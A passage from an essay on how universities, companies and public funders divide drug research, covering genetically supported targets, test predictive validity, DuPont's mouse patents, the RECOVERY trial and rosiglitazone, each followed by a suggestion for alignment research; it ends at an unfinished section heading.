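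Academics, charities and companies all helped to produce this evidence. Minikel and colleagues drew on OMIM, a catalogue of single-gene diseases maintained by Johns Hopkins University, and on UK Biobank, a charity with genetic and health data from about half a million volunteers. They also used FinnGen, a partnership between Finnish public institutions and drug companies. King, Davis and Degner (2019), researchers at the drug company AbbVie, had already retested an earlier estimate that genetic support doubles a drug's chance of approval. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, they confirmed that supported drugs did better in phases 2 and 3. Unlike Bayer and Amgen, they were checking a general method for choosing targets, and they published a full analysis.

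Most of the genetic evidence in these analyses appeared after companies had started the programmes. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that the earlier estimates leave it unclear how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets. King and colleagues partly answered this objection. They tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

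Even good genetic evidence takes a long time to use and leaves many candidates to sort through. Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes inspired by genetics took an average of 13 years to get from the genetic discovery to a first trial. They also give the example of type 2 diabetes, for which launched drugs target four of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of diabetes. Large population studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes before 2020, but these added only one more target of a launched drug.

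### Why a better test can replace many more tests

Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, argue in general for evidence that comes closer to the patient. They measure a test's predictive validity by the correlation, r, between its scores for candidate drugs or targets and how useful those candidates prove in people. Choosing by score is no better than choosing at random when r is 0, while the top-scoring candidate is always the best one when r is 1.

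A simple model shows how much r matters. Suppose that the test scores and the true outcomes both follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that their correlation is r. A candidate with a score of s then has an expected outcome of r × s. If a laboratory tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average be the expected maximum of N random draws, so the expected outcome of its choice is:

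expected outcome = r × expected maximum of N draws

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because each additional candidate is less likely to beat the best one so far. The table gives the expected outcome of the chosen candidate.

| Candidates tested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
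| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 |

A laboratory that tests 10 candidates with r = 0.5 can expect an outcome of 0.77, slightly better than the 0.75 of a laboratory that tests 100 candidates with r = 0.3. The better test needs a tenth as many candidates, so it saves money as long as it costs less than ten times as much per candidate.

Scannell and colleagues used a different measure, the share of selected candidates that are actually good. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising r by 0.1 can help more than testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. In the simple model, the gains are that large only when a laboratory is already testing many candidates. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing 9 more candidates if the laboratory is testing 10, and about as much as testing 11,000 more if it is testing 1,000.

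The history of antibiotics offers some support. According to Scannell and colleagues, testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 was more productive than screening about 10 million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the easiest discoveries had not yet been made in 1930.

For decades, researchers screened cancer drugs on fast-growing cancer cells. The drugs they selected worked well against a few fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but had limited use against most others, so the screening predicted well for only some patients.

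A test's reproducibility limits its predictive validity. If two runs of a test correlate at only 0.36 and their errors are independent, neither run can correlate above 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with the true outcome. But a reproducible test can still be useless, since a drug might reliably cure mice without helping people.

These figures overstate companies' incentive to build better tests. A company can patent a molecule, but competitors can soon benefit from a better test, for instance when trial results become public or staff change jobs. Scannell and colleagues see a case for more public funding but doubt that academics are set up for the expensive and often dull work of building and calibrating tests. They propose that companies share the cost.

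It is also hard to find out how predictive a test is. Candidates that score badly rarely reach patients, so nobody learns how many of them would have worked. Scannell and colleagues say that even with unbiased data, researchers would need sample sizes in the hundreds to confidently tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

### A suggestion for alignment research

The same arithmetic applies to experiments on small open-weight models used in place of frontier models. It suggests that a university group with little compute can compete with a company that runs ten times as many experiments, if the group's experiments are sufficiently more predictive.

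Once the group publishes its better test, however, the company can use it too. In the example above, the company's expected outcome would rise from 0.75 to 1.25, while the university's would stay at 0.77. The test would then be more valuable than any method the university had used it to select. Academics earn credit when other people use their methods, so they have a reason to develop such tests, but funders would have to pay for the calibration.

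How to improve a small experiment depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose its correlation with the frontier result is 0.5, and only random variation between training runs keeps it from being higher. With a budget of 40 runs, a group could test 40 ideas once each, for an expected outcome of 1.08, or test 10 ideas four times each and average the results, which would raise the correlation to 0.76 and the expected outcome to 1.16. If instead the correlation is low because small models behave differently from large ones, repetition will not help. The group would first have to learn which results carry over, for example by trying methods whose effects on frontier models are already known.

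To test the suggestion, researchers could rank a few hundred changes to model training by their effects on small models, once with a standard experiment and once with an improved one. They would publish both rankings before trying the same changes on larger open-weight models, and a developer could then try a sample on a frontier model. The suggestion is wrong if the improved ranking predicts the later results no better than the standard one, or if the improvement uses more compute than testing extra candidates would. Even a good result would show only that small experiments predict a proxy for alignment.

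Published findings also need to be checked by someone with a stake in whether they are true. A developer that plans to use a published method in its next model is in much the same position as Bayer, since it will waste money and time if the method does not work. Outsiders can do some of this checking, as they have with sparse autoencoders, a method for finding concepts inside a model. But only the developer can check a method on its own unreleased models. It should name the papers it checked and describe the failures, so that other researchers do not keep building on results that failed. If such checks nearly always confirm the published results, alignment research needs them less than cancer biology did. A developer has no comparable incentive to confirm a finding that its own model is dangerous, so someone who does not profit from the model should check findings of that kind.

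## Engineered mice: what happened when universities got cheap access to a patented tool

Outsiders can check or build on a company's work only if they can get the materials they need. In the early 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two methods of engineering mice that many academic biologists wanted to use, and few universities would accept its terms. At the end of the decade the NIH negotiated free use for academic research. Access to mice made by other methods stayed the same, so economists could compare the two groups of mice to estimate what academics did with the new access.

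### The mice and DuPont's terms

For most of the twentieth century, scientists who wanted a mouse with a particular disease had to breed from animals that had developed it naturally. Genetic engineering let them alter a chosen gene instead. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes three methods that changed the field.

The knock-out method removes a gene so that scientists can see what goes wrong without it. The University of Utah patented the method but never enforced the patent against other researchers.

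An OncoMouse carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer, so scientists can study how tumours develop and test treatments. Philip Leder and a colleague at Harvard made the first one using a human gene known to cause breast cancer, and DuPont paid for part of the work. In 1988 it became the first patented animal, and Harvard gave DuPont the exclusive commercial rights, according to CBS News.

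DuPont's own scientists developed Cre-lox, which gives finer control. Cre is an enzyme that cuts DNA at short sequences called lox sites. If scientists place lox sites on either side of a gene, then breed the mouse with one that makes Cre only in the liver, some offspring lose the gene only in the liver. This reduces the compensation that can make ordinary knock-out mice misleading. However, The Jackson Laboratory's *Combating the challenge of off-target Cre effects in research* warns that many strains also make Cre in unintended tissues, which can confuse the results.

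A university needed a licence from DuPont to use either of its methods. The company required annual reports on the research, restricted the informal exchange of mice between laboratories and claimed revenue from any commercial product the research led to. Lawyers call this last condition a reach-through right.

Few institutions signed. Some scientists shared mice privately, against their universities' advice, and those who had made Cre-lox mice often wanted co-authorship in return for sharing them. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds and distributes research mice, announced that it would supply OncoMice without a licence, despite DuPont's patent, but it did not supply Cre-lox mice. Scientists could make their own mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

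### The agreements of 1998 and 1999

Academics protested throughout the 1990s. In *Joint Recommendations*, two expert groups on mouse genetics called for limits on reach-through claims and a solution to DuPont's patents on both methods.

The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, announced an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox in August 1998. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) let the agency's own scientists and the institutions it funded use the method for free in noncommercial research. They could not use it for a company's direct benefit, for work on plants or to build libraries of altered mouse stem cells. The NIH also agreed to give DuPont samples of any Cre-lox material it made, if the company asked.

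In a separate deal, DuPont allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed Cre-lox mice and distribute them to universities and companies. In *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, a DuPont vice-president told Russo that other companies could also give academics free use of an invention while keeping reasonable commercial rights.

The OncoMouse agreement took effect in July 1999, after four years of negotiation (Fenwick, *Managing Innovation*). NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) allowed free research use but expressly barred academics from testing compounds for companies. It also left each university to sign its own agreement with DuPont. In 2003 the University of California system refused to sign a licence because of DuPont's demands (Los Angeles Times, 2003). However, the university's Davis campus accepted them after one of its researchers received a warning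 letter for breeding engineered mice without permission.

The Cre-lox agreement changed more than the OncoMouse agreement did, because Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. Scientists willing to risk a lawsuit could already order OncoMice from the Jackson Laboratory.

### What academics did with the mice

Scientists who create a new strain of mouse publish a paper describing it, which later users of the strain normally cite. Murray and colleagues collected 2,171 such papers from 1987 to 1998 and traced 432,083 citations to them up to 2006. Only 130 of the papers described mice that the agreements covered, 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on OncoMice. The others described knock-out mice and natural mutants.

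Murray and colleagues compared the change in citations to papers on the affected mice with the change for papers on other mice. A simple comparison of the years before and after the agreements would mislead, because citations to a paper rise and fall as it ages. Suppose citations to affected papers rise from 10 to 12 a year, while citations to similar unaffected papers fall from 10 to 9. The estimated effect is a 33% rise (1.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.33). This natural experiment works if nothing else happened at the same time to the affected mice alone. New projects take time to reach print, so Murray and colleagues estimated the main effect from the second year after each agreement.

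The agreements raised citations by an estimated 30%. The rise was 22% in the second to fourth years after an agreement and 43% from the fifth year on. The affected papers averaged 12 to 15 citations a year, so a 30% rise means only three or four more citing papers a year for each mouse. Citations in 50 leading journals rose by 41%, which suggests that the additional papers were not mostly minor ones.

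Murray and colleagues also checked whether each citing paper's senior author, institutions, journal or topic keywords were new to research on that mouse.

| What they counted | Change among those new to the mouse | Change among those already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13%, not significant |
| Institutions | +27% | +13%, significant only at the 10% level |
| Topic keywords | +26% | −8%, not significant |
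| Journals | +38% | +20% |

Most of the growth came from people who had not used the mouse before, and they studied different things with it. If the agreements had only helped existing users, most of the increase would be in the right-hand column.

The two agreements also affected different kinds of research. Citations to Cre-lox papers more than doubled in basic research journals and barely changed in applied ones. Citations to OncoMouse papers rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. Murray and colleagues attribute this to different obstacles. Scientists had struggled to get Cre-lox mice for any purpose. The main deterrent to using OncoMice was DuPont's legal claim, which mattered most to people whose work might lead to a product.

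### How far to trust the estimates

The Cre-lox results depend on only 28 papers. Murray and colleagues found no significant sign that citations to the affected mice were already growing faster than citations to other mice before the agreements, but they acknowledge their year-by-year estimates are imprecise.

The researchers also ran a stricter analysis that allowed the affected papers to follow a different trend from the others even without an agreement. The immediate rise in citations shrank to about 15%, followed by further growth of about 5% a year. The gap between new and established authors was no longer statistically significant. The draft still reports a significant gap for keywords, but the stated gap is twice the difference between the draft's own two estimates. The evidence that scientists used the mice more is therefore stronger than the evidence on who the additional users were.

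Some of the additional papers probably replaced others. Murray and colleagues say that scientists deterred by the licence had worked on different projects instead, so part of the increase may be scientists switching mice. A switch from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse would also reduce citations in the comparison group, making the effect look larger. Switching could still be worthwhile, since the scientists presumably chose the more suitable mouse, but total research output would have grown by less than 30%.

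Citations are an imperfect record of who used the mice. Scientists may cite a paper without using the mouse, and before the agreements, some who used unlicensed mice may have been reluctant to reveal it. The keywords are a little more reliable than they might seem, because the citation database assigns them and authors cannot choose fashionable ones. But a new keyword shows only that the topic was new for that mouse, and doesn't measure whether the question was a good one.

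Murray and Stern studied the opposite change and found that citations to a discovery decline modestly after its owner receives a patent on it. This makes the result for mice less likely to be peculiar to DuPont's deal.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) published a revised version of the mouse study under the same title and again found that openness brought in new researchers and more varied research. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows the pattern for papers from 1992 to 1994. Papers citing the knock-out mice added fewer new keywords each year, as usually happens when a line of research matures, but for Cre-lox mice and OncoMice the number rose again after the agreements.

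### Whether free access discouraged new mice

The agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, according to the published version of the study. This result goes against the usual argument for patents, which is that people will invent less if others can use their inventions cheaply.

This is reassuring about academics, who made many of the new strains and benefit when other scientists use and cite them, but it is much weaker evidence about companies. DuPont had already developed Cre-lox when it signed, and it kept the right to charge commercial users. Some companies might invest less in making research tools if they expected to have to give every future one to universities for free, and a study of mice made with existing methods could not detect that.

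### Why universities might do the early research

Two of the economists who worked on the mouse study had earlier helped develop a theory of why universities should do some research and companies the rest. The theory, set out in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008), assumes that scientists value choosing their own work and will accept lower pay in return.

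In the model, a product requires several stages of research, and each must succeed before the next can begin. At any stage, a scientist can take the practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or follow another interest, which does not advance the product. Scientists learn which they prefer only after seeing the problem, and they prefer the practical approach with probability a. If they have to do the work they like less, they lose z in satisfaction.

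A university lets its scientists choose and pays them a wage of w. A company makes them take the practical line. It cannot credibly promise them freedom, because once they have started, its manager will always do better by directing them. Scientists know this and expect to do unwelcome work with probability 1 − a, so they ask for an additional (1 − a)z. If success at this stage is worth N, the value of being able to start the next one, the expected payoffs after wages are:

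company = pN − w − (1 − a)z

university = apN − w

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − a)(pN − z). The company is therefore the better choice when pN is greater than z, meaning the expected gain from keeping the scientist on the practical line exceeds the cost of forcing them to stay on it. Neither w nor a affects which is better.

Suppose there are two stages and the finished product is worth 40, with a = 0.6, p = 0.5, z = 10 and w = 2. The company has to pay 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6. The calculation starts with the last stage, because its payoff determines what success in the first stage is worth.

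| Stage | Value of success | Company | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 40 | 0.5 × 40 − 6 = 14 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 − 2 = 10 |
| First | 14 | 0.5 × 14 − 6 = 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 14 − 2 = 2.2 |

The best plan is for the university to do the first stage and the company the last, for a payoff of 2.2. If either does both stages, the payoff is only 1.0. However, the best plan finishes the product only 15% of the time, compared with 25% when the company does both stages. The university is the better choice for the first stage only because its scientist costs so much less.

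Universities can also improve a project's chance of success if it can employ many scientists, because a company that has to pay high wages will hire few of them for a distant reward. In an eight-stage example by Aghion and colleagues, moving the project to a company two stages too early cuts the chance of success from 7.8% to 4.4%. But they assume that academic scientists cost nothing.

### The value of following other interests

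So far, a scientist's other interests have had no value in the model. Aghion and colleagues also consider the case where those interests sometimes open new lines of research too far from a product for a company to pursue. Suppose a scientist who leaves the practical line has a one-in-ten chance of starting new research worth 20. That adds 2 to the value of letting them leave, so the company is now better only when pN exceeds 12, rather than 10. In the first stage of the example, the university's payoff rises from 2.2 to 3.0.

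In an earlier version of the model, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2005) use Myriad, a company that held exclusive commercial rights to tests and treatments based on two breast cancer genes, to illustrate the problem. Such a company might put all its scientists on a project two stages from sale and ignore one five stages away, even if the second would be worth more with scientists paid university wages. The example is hypothetical and does not show that Myriad did this.

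Access to other people's tools strengthens the case for academic freedom. In the 2009 draft, Murray and colleagues suggest that a scientist who does not want to pursue one project may take up another if its materials are available. If that happens a quarter of the time, the chance that a university scientist does practical work on either project rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the university's first-stage payoff in the basic example rises from 2.2 to 2.9.

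The new lines of research matter more to the theory than the cheap labour. The company in the example pays three times the university's wage, but Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern that compared offers made to the same biology PhDs and found pay differences of roughly 20–30%. With a premium of 25%, z would be only 1.25, and the university would be the better choice only when success was worth less than 2.5. It would lose money at that value, so it would have no useful role. But if its scientists can also start new research, on the same terms as before, the university is again the better choice when success is worth between 4 and 6.5.

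Aghion and colleagues reply that pay offers understate the difference, because they leave out both the scientists who would never consider working for a company and the cost of supervising those who do. These points are reasonable, but neither gives a figure for z.

Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, counted papers and patents that used knock-out or Cre-lox mice. Public institutions contributed to nearly all the papers and kept publishing at a high rate for years. Company patents rose quickly, then fell faster than public ones. This fits the idea that companies take the projects closest to a product and then move on. However, companies have reasons to patent their work and not publish it at any stage of research, so a lack of papers does not prove that they did no early work. Some of the later patent applications may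 also have been pending when the count ended in 2009.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a scientist has the same chance of success, p, in a university as in a company. If the company had better equipment, such as far more compute, its p would be higher and it might be the better choice even for early stages.

The model also leaves out the value of independence, as does the simple arithmetic of comparative advantage. Testing whether a company's drug causes heart attacks is practical work close to the market, so under the model the company would do it.

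Real institutions are also less extreme than those in the model. Some companies let researchers spend a day a week on their own ideas, and academics compete for prizes and citations that push them towards particular topics. Aghion and colleagues added both to the model and found that universities should still come first. But if prizes and citations draw academics to the same fashionable topics, freedom will produce less variety than it does in the model.

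### A suggestion for alignment research

The experience with engineered mice suggests that cheap access to AI models would lead alignment researchers to ask a wider range of questions and write more papers. People who had never used a model for research would try it on problems that its developer and existing users had not thought of.

A developer or funder could test this by offering free access to a model through a lottery among qualified applicants, including groups that had never studied one. Two years later, reviewers who did not know which groups had won would classify the topics of every group's papers. The suggestion is wrong if the winners publish more than the losers but are no more likely to study topics that were new to research on that model. Because chance would decide who got access, a lottery would avoid some of the doubts about the mouse study. It would need a few hundred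 applicants to detect an effect as large as the one Murray and colleagues found.

The test would have to cover the terms of access. DuPont's licence deterred scientists with its reporting rules and its claim on later products, and a developer could deter them too by insisting on approving papers or forbidding certain experiments. The lottery could give every winner free access but attach such conditions for only some of them.

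Timing is a bigger problem in AI than it was with mice. The agreements had their largest effects on citations five or more years later, and most frontier models stay in use for far less time than that. Access that carries over from one model to the next would be closer to what the NIH obtained than access to a single model.

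## RECOVERY: a large drug trial run by a university

Academics could study engineered mice in their own laboratories once they had permission, but a phase 3 trial requires thousands of patients and the staff to treat and follow them. Companies usually pay for these trials, rather than public funders. In March 2020, however, researchers at the University of Oxford started RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, and in under 100 days they found a drug that saved lives.

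### How the trial worked

Martin Landray, one of the trial's two leaders, knew that Ebola researchers had prepared so slowly that the outbreak passed before they were ready to test treatments, according to The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial*. His team wrote the RECOVERY protocol in two days and went from first meeting to first patient in nine, according to James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*.

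The team adapted the design of ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial that required very little work from busy hospitals. Almost anyone in hospital with suspected or confirmed Covid-19 could join, unless their doctor thought taking part would put them at substantial risk. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospital staff trained themselves in 20 minutes, gave patients a three-page leaflet, and filled in a one-page form at the start and another when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days. The Oxford team got other information from more than 40 national datasets, using each patient's UK National Health Service (NHS) number.

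A web-based system assigned treatments at random, and patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. That knowledge can bias judgements such as how ill someone feels, but it is much less likely to bias the trial's main outcome, which was death from any cause within 28 days.

RECOVERY began with four drugs and a group that received only usual care. The team could drop a drug or add another without starting a new trial. Sharing one comparison group also reduced the number of patients needed. The uncertainty in a comparison between groups of size a and b depends on 1/a + 1/b, if death rates are similar. A trial with 2,000 patients on each of four drugs and 4,000 on usual care needs 12,000 patients. Four separate trials, each with two equal groups, would need about 21,300 in total to be equally precise.

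### A drug that worked and one that did not

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. Early in the pandemic, many guidelines advised against steroids for Covid-19, yet some hospitals gave them to as many as half their patients. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report the trial's final results in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*. A rate ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with the drug.

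| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio, adjusted for age (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
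| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

After adjustment for age, dexamethasone prevented about one death for every 8 patients on a ventilator and every 24 on oxygen. It did not help patients who needed neither, and it may have harmed them.

The team added the age adjustment after noticing that the dexamethasone group was, by chance, 1.1 years older on average. The unadjusted results were similar, which matters because researchers can change an analysis late to get the answer they want. A later analysis of seven trials, including RECOVERY, confirmed that steroids help critically ill patients.

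Only a large trial could have shown this clearly. With 100 patients in each group, one would expect about 23 deaths with dexamethasone and 26 without, a gap that chance could easily produce. Even RECOVERY's interim results could have been misleading. On 28 May an independent committee, which had access to results the Oxford team could not see, found fewer deaths overall but apparent harm in patients who were not on oxygen. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains that the committee therefore wanted complete follow-up before anyone announced a result. In the final figures, chance could explain the apparent harm. Oxford announced the benefit at lunchtime on 16 June, and it had become policy by tea time, Landray recalled in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work*.

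The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, did not save lives. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug died (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The confidence interval for the rate ratio, 0.97 to 1.23, is consistent with at most a very small benefit. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* combined 28 trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, a closely related drug, with 10,319 patients. RECOVERY and Solidarity, a trial run by the World Health Organization (WHO), supplied nearly two-thirds of those patients. The other 26 trials averaged about 144 patients each.

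### Cost and speed

By April 2023 RECOVERY had enrolled more than 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed medical practice. Buccheri and colleagues put its final cost at £20 million, or roughly £400 per patient, not counting the drugs. In the company accounts that Zhou and colleagues used, phase 3 testing cost an average of $298 million per drug, more than ten times as much as RECOVERY.

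This comparison overstates RECOVERY's advantage. The NHS already employed the staff who enrolled the patients and already kept the records. The first drugs in RECOVERY had been in use for years, whereas a company with a new drug may have to run several trials and collect much more information on side effects.

A Swedish trial called TASTE allows a fairer comparison. It tested whether doctors treating heart attack patients should suck out the clot before reopening the blocked artery. A national registry already recorded these patients, so the researchers used it to randomise them within seconds and took data on deaths from the population register. They enrolled 7,244 people in under three years and found that removing the clot made no difference to deaths. Buccheri and colleagues, some of whom work on the Swedish registry trials, note that a conventional industry-funded trial of the same question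 cost far more and reached a consistent result. That trial had 10,732 patients and also found an increased risk of stroke with clot removal, so the extra spending may have produced some useful information.

RECOVERY was also much faster than a typical phase 3 trial, which takes one to four years according to the FDA. This was partly due to the disease, since hospitals were full of eligible patients and most of those who died did so within weeks. The same design could not quickly test a drug for a disease that takes years to progress.

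### What made it possible

RECOVERY depended most on a health service that already had the patients, their records and a national network of research nurses. In a slide presentation citing a New York Times article, Landray (2020) listed other factors: national authorities approved the protocol quickly, every hospital used the same one, and health service leaders backed it. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations wrote to staff that giving patients unproven treatments outside a trial they could have joined wasted an opportunity to learn.

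The Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health Research, both public bodies, were the main funders of RECOVERY. Their money let the researchers run a trial that no company had much reason to run. Many manufacturers sell dexamethasone cheaply, so a company that paid to show that the drug worked would have helped its competitors as much as itself. Companies also have little reason to test their own drugs alongside their rivals' in one trial.

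Some drug companies did help once the trial existed. Roche donated tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, and Regeneron supplied its antibody treatment. RECOVERY found both beneficial. AbbVie provided some supplies of an HIV drug combination, which the trial found had no benefit. Oxford held the full database and analysed it, and the funders had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Several investigators, including Landray, had research grants from drug companies, but those companies did not control the trial.

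### Attempts elsewhere and since

Few other researchers managed anything similar during the pandemic. In *COVID-19 clinical trials*, Tikkinen, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2020) counted more than 2,000 planned drug studies and judged that most had delivered little or no directly useful information. The exceptions they named were RECOVERY, Solidarity and a 1,059-patient NIH trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir.

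The WHO's Solidarity trial suggests that a single national health service is helpful but not essential. The trial had enrolled over 14,000 patients in more than 30 countries by the end of January 2021, but then had to pause recruitment for months because of logistical problems. According to the James Lind Library, doctors in many countries had also written unproven drugs into local guidelines, which made it harder to assign patients to go without them. RECOVERY grew slowly abroad. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* lists 177 participating hospital organisations in the UK but only 15 hospitals elsewhere.

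Even in the UK, a trial's success depended on where its patients were. PRINCIPLE, a British trial of treatments for people ill outside hospital, also tested several drugs at once. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports that the comparison included only 190 people on the drug and 194 on usual care. Seven people on the drug and six on usual care went to hospital or died. The result was compatible with anything from the drug cutting the odds of this by nearly two-thirds to tripling them.

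RECOVERY could have been faster still. It enrolled about 10% to 15% of Covid-19 inpatients, depending on the estimate. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (2025) calculates that two research nurses at every NHS hospital could have raised this to 50%, at a cost well within what the NHS normally pays for a comparable health benefit.

Those nurses would have had to leave other work. Many of RECOVERY's nurses had moved from other research, and Policy Exchange's *How can clinical research remain a central mission for the NHS* (2022) describes how trials unrelated to Covid-19 stopped and then struggled to restart. Comparative advantage depends on the value of the research that other teams gave up, which the £20 million does not include.

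Sweden provides better evidence that the model can work outside an emergency. By January 2025, researchers there had started five more registry trials of medical devices, with both public and company money, and had completed one. Buccheri and colleagues warn that the approach is harder to use for rare diseases and for procedures that surgeons are still learning. It also suits outcomes such as death better than outcomes that require judgment.

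### Studies of people using AI

The closest counterpart in AI is research on how models affect the people who use them, such as whether users become emotionally dependent on a model or lose skills. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Fourteen of the interviewees worked or studied at universities, two at nonprofits and one at a company.

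Interviewees said that many companies and nonprofits lack formal ethics review, which makes it hard for them to run risky studies on people. One nonprofit manager worked around this by funding fellowships for university students. Universities have review boards, although one academic complained that waiting for approval can interrupt a project. Ethics rules were a fairly small obstacle in the survey, where respondents rated their effect at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time, 2.3 for lack of money and 1.8 for lack of participants.

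One researcher abandoned plans for a $300,000 study of people interacting with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. By that estimate, the study would have cost as much as more than 300 such papers.

AI companies already have users and records of what those users do. Bo and colleagues regard this data as a major advantage of industry, and propose that nonprofits arrange for academics to use it under independent ethics oversight. Several interviewees doubted the neutrality or rigour of company research. The nonprofit manager pointed out that companies have a commercial incentive to make their models look robust. Two others cited a 2014 experiment on Facebook users' emotions as an ethical failure. But one student thought AI safety researchers were prejudiced against academic work, and the nonprofit manager called existing trials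 of people working with AI poorly designed.

Only one interviewee worked for a company, so the study is better evidence of how outsiders see company research than of how companies do it. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteered for interviews probably already favoured research with human participants.

Universities therefore have ethics review and no product to sell, as Oxford did, but they have no equivalent of the NHS. The NHS had no commercial stake in whether dexamethasone worked. An AI company that gave researchers access to its users would be letting them test its own product, and it could withdraw access if it disliked the results. School systems, hospitals and large employers that use AI are closer to the NHS in this respect. They could randomly assign consenting staff or students to different models, although they could not see or change how developers had trained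 those models.

### A suggestion for alignment research

RECOVERY suggests that universities can run large tests when an institution that already has the subjects or systems gives researchers access to them. In alignment research, a developer might train several versions of a model to flatter users less, then let a university randomly assign consenting users to the versions. The university would choose the main outcome in advance, keep the data and publish whatever it found. All the new versions could share one comparison group, as the drugs in RECOVERY did.

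A funder could test the suggestion by paying for the same study twice, once inside such an institution and once with participants the university recruits itself. It would repeat this for perhaps ten questions and compare how many people completed each study, how long it took and its full cost, including the institution's staff. The suggestion is wrong if the studies inside institutions are no larger or faster for the money, or if the institutions often block publication.

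The hardest part of RECOVERY to copy may be its outcome measure. Hospitals already record deaths, and everyone agrees on what counts as one. A study of flattery by AI models would need a measure nearly as clear, such as whether users correct a factual mistake after the model has had a chance to point it out.

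## Rosiglitazone: outside researchers re-examine a company's drug

The RECOVERY team ran its own trial and held all the data. Researchers who want to check a company's drug usually have to rely on the company's own trials, and companies have often published only some of them. In 2004, a lawsuit over an antidepressant led GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) to post its trial results online. Three years later, two outside researchers analyzed those results and reported that the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks.

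### Early warning signs

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, makes the body respond better to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Lowering blood sugar protects the small blood vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but its effect on heart disease is hard to predict. Measuring blood sugar was therefore a cheap way to test the drug, but no one knew how well the results predicted deaths from cardiovascular disease, which causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes.

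*Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris* describes two warning signs in the small studies done before approval. The drug raised LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by an average of 18.6%. Patients taking it also had more heart problems caused by poor blood supply, with a hazard ratio of 1.8, although the confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.6 meant chance could explain the difference. European regulators approved the drug in 2000 but required a long trial, called RECORD, of its effects on the heart. Rosiglitazone later became the best-selling diabetes drug in the world.

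### The lawsuit and the register

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK over its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had withheld trials in which the drug worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents and sometimes made suicidal thoughts more likely. GSK settled in August for $2.5 million. The settlement also required it to post a summary of every trial conducted after 27 December 2000, including side effects and whether the trial had ended early, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, calls the result the industry's first comprehensive register.

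Thirty GSK employees spent a month preparing 65 trials of rosiglitazone. GSK then combined its trials in two analyses. The first, in 2005, found a 29% higher risk of heart problems from poor blood supply, which was not statistically significant, and the second, in 2006, found a 31% higher risk (Moynihan, 2010, *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science*). GSK gave both analyses to the FDA. The agency approved new cardiovascular warnings in 2006, but the drug did not carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about heart attacks until November 2007. By then, outside researchers had published their own analysis.

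### Combining 42 trials

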